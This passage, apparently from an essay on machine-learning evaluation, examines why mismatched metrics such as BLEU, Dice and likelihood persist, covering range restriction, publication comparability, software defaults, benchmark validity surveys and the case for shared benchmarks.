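Researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), the correlation between a version of ROUGE and human judgement is near zero for summarisation systems with similar scores. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) found that correlations for speech-quality measures changed greatly when the recordings were split into narrower bands of quality. In chemistry, Alampara and colleagues mention a widely used solubility dataset whose values span more than 13 orders of magnitude.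 A model can get a good correlation on it without resolving the much smaller differences that matter in drug discovery.

Removing weak systems can also have little effect on the correlation between rankings. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compared rankings of 75 search systems based on human judgements with rankings based on a language model's judgements. Removing the worst 15 systems lowered Kendall's correlation only from 0.89 to 0.84. Even so, one system scored 0.81 under the language model's judgements and 0.63 under human judgements.

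A metric can be useful even if its correlation among good systems is low. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recalls that the psychologist Cyril Burt objected to judging an entrance examination by how well it ranks the students who passed. The examination may already have been useful for keeping out those who would have failed. Similarly, BLEU may be good enough for rejecting a broken translation system. But most papers compare a new system with the best existing one, and the relevant correlation for that comparison is the one among good systems.

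Range restriction could help explain why BLEU worked better on the varied dental reports than on the more uniform ReXVal ones. It can't explain the protein results, because under the formula it can shrink a positive correlation but never make it negative, and the largest protein models predicted fitness worse as their likelihood rose. In materials science, energy error and stability rankings agreed more closely as models improved, whereas range restriction would have made them agree less.

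### Papers need numbers that match earlier papers

A new translation system is easier to publish if its score can go in the same table as those of older systems. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% used BLEU. It was the only evidence of translation quality in 74.3% of the papers overall and in 82.1% of those from 2019 and 2020. During the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said were better, but 89% of these never appeared in another translation paper at the main conferences.

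Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, found BLEU in 341 of 345 papers from 2020 to 2023, again 98.8%, and COMET in 36. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) says that nearly all translation papers reported BLEU "until recently", which suggests that the habit is weakening. Image captioning has a similar history. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) identified 71 metrics in 314 papers, but five of them, including BLEU, have dominated since 2015, although the share of word-overlap metrics has begun to fall.

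These surveys measure what researchers do but not why they do it. Marie and colleagues assume that comparability is one motive, and they quote a reviewer who was suspicious of a paper because it reported another metric and "no BLEU". Some competition organisers gave more direct evidence when they told the Metrics Reloaded team that they had followed common practice, but they account for only a quarter of the competitions.

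Comparisons of published BLEU scores are often less sound than they look. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of translation papers copied scores from earlier work, but BLEU depends on how the text is split into tokens. Marie and colleagues processed the output of one Japanese-to-English system in several common ways and got BLEU scores from 25.5 to 27.8, a gap larger than many claimed improvements. On the same task, a rival system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than this one, but this one ranked first on ChrF and in the human evaluation.

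Researchers probably also keep using Dice because it lets them compare new results with old ones. That was not enough to keep BLEU in use for code generation, where researchers moved to pass@k soon after OpenAI published a set of problems with tests. Once there was an easy and obviously better way to judge a program, the old BLEU scores were no longer useful for comparison.

### Software supplies a default

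Libraries such as scikit-learn and those from Hugging Face come with default scores and losses, and many users probably keep them. The best evidence for this concerns a smaller choice, how to combine BLEU scores across sentences. The popular tools SacreBLEU and Moses add up all the matches in a test set before dividing, which gives long sentences more weight. Suppose 9 of 10 words match in a short sentence and 45 of 90 in a long one. Adding first gives 54/100, or 0.54, while averaging the two sentences' scores gives (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 0.70.

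Cavalin and colleagues found that only ten of the 341 papers with BLEU scores stated how they combined results across sentences. Another 210 referred to a tool that, by default, adds up the counts from all sentences before computing the score, so most of those papers probably used that method. One paper averaged the scores of individual sentences.

The default may be the worse choice. On translations in three language pairs with detailed human ratings, BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.425 with the default and 0.776 with averaging. On eight pairs with simpler ratings, the correlations were -0.006 and 0.729. But these results come from a single year's competition, and the default doesn't always do so badly. In the 2019 data, Mathur and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.81 for the default on every language pair that contained outliers.

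The count suggests that researchers keep defaults without comment, but it can't separate the influence of the software from that of convention. There seems to be no study of what researchers reported after a library changed its default metric, so the idea that software defaults keep unsuitable metrics in use remains a plausible conjecture. It explains little about feeds, whose owners build their own ranking systems and deliberately choose what to maximise.

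### The people who bear the errors don't see the score

Researchers who report a model's Dice score may never meet the patients whose cancers it misses. In 2012, Wagstaff described this gap between researchers and the people their work affects. Of the 148 conference papers with experiments that she surveyed, 34 used only synthetic data or data from one public archive. Researchers had competed for years to classify the archive's irises and mushrooms, but she saw no sign that botanists or mycologists had any use for the results. Reviewers didn't ask what a gain in accuracy would change outside machine learning, so authors had little reason to find out.

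She suggested reporting money or lives saved, or unnecessary operations avoided, and inviting experts from the field to publish short comments alongside a new method. One of her examples is a system that detects when a baby is short of oxygen during birth. Its developers worked with doctors and reported that it could have detected half the cases early enough to intervene, with a false-positive rate of 7.5%. A doctor can judge whether the system is worth having much more easily from those figures than from an AUC.

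For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. One example in the paper is a set of mathematics problems from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's success doesn't show that it can handle larger ones.

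| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Score at least partly by exact match with a reference answer | 81.3% |
| Give some evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggest that their design better reflects what users want. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

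Both reviews show that evaluation often takes place far from use. Neither tests whether this distance makes mismatches last longer, so that explanation is still a conjecture. A few cases support it. Programmers can run a model's code themselves, and they replaced BLEU quickly. At Michigan, nurses complained about the sepsis alerts before the study of the model's AUC. Facebook fits the explanation less well, because the company surveyed its users within months and still kept most of the ranking.

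### The case for shared metrics

The statistician David Donoho makes the main opposing argument in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He attributes rapid progress in data-driven research to the combination of shared data, shared code, and challenges with a defined task and score. Anyone can rerun the best current method, change one part, and see at once whether the score improves. Many groups doing this in parallel produce much higher scores than any would alone.

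Fields that lack one of the three don't get this fast cycle. In clinical research, for example, teams can share their methods and goals, but each has its own patients rather than a common dataset. If every translation group had designed a metric for its own users, nobody could have told which of two methods was better without running both.

This is a strong reason to have a common score but a weaker reason to keep an inherited one. Matbench Discovery and HumanEval are also shared tests that attracted many competing models, and their designers chose scores to suit the task. Donoho claims that the process raises performance on the task's metric, so how much users gain depends on how well that metric matches the target. Alampara and colleagues call benchmark improvements that bring no practical benefit "phantom progress". They trace it partly to a habit of measuring what is easy to measure,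 such as a crystal's formation energy, and neglecting harder questions, such as whether anyone can make the crystal.

Changing a common score also makes old results less useful for comparison. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting both scores for a few years, or by publishing their models' outputs so that others can rescore them. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend publishing the outputs, which works for text and images but not for a feed whose users are no longer there to respond.

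### How the cases differ

Meteorologists already knew that the double penalty distorted the evaluation of forecasts, but training on squared error made it affect the forecasts themselves. A validation study of the old physical models could not have measured that effect.

Other mismatches appear only at a certain scale. A biologist who compared small protein models in 2018 would have correctly found that, among them, a better fit went with better predictions. Similarly, better search systems retrieve more distracting passages. Repeating the validation with each generation of models would catch changes that a single early study would miss. Scale can also shrink a mismatch, as it often does in control when the predictor is a large network.

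The cases also differ in whether anyone responds to the score. Alampara and colleagues contrast measurements of things that exist independently, such as length, with constructed measures, such as school grades or a researcher's citation count. People change their behaviour to do well on constructed measures. Publishers and political parties rewrote their posts to suit Facebook's ranking, whereas a crystal stays the same whatever metric a laboratory uses. A study done before the ranking launched would have used posts written under the old system and missed this change in behaviour.

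Several inherited measures are still useful within limits we can state in advance. BLEU can track changes to a single translation system, Dice suits the segmentation of large organs, and likelihood detects anomalies well in most tables of measurements. Safe limits are harder to name for likelihood as a measure of image quality. Sometimes an inherited measure is also the best option available. Cavalin and colleagues point out that neural translation metrics cover roughly a hundred of nearly 7,000 languages, so researchers working on the others still need scores that count matching words or characters.
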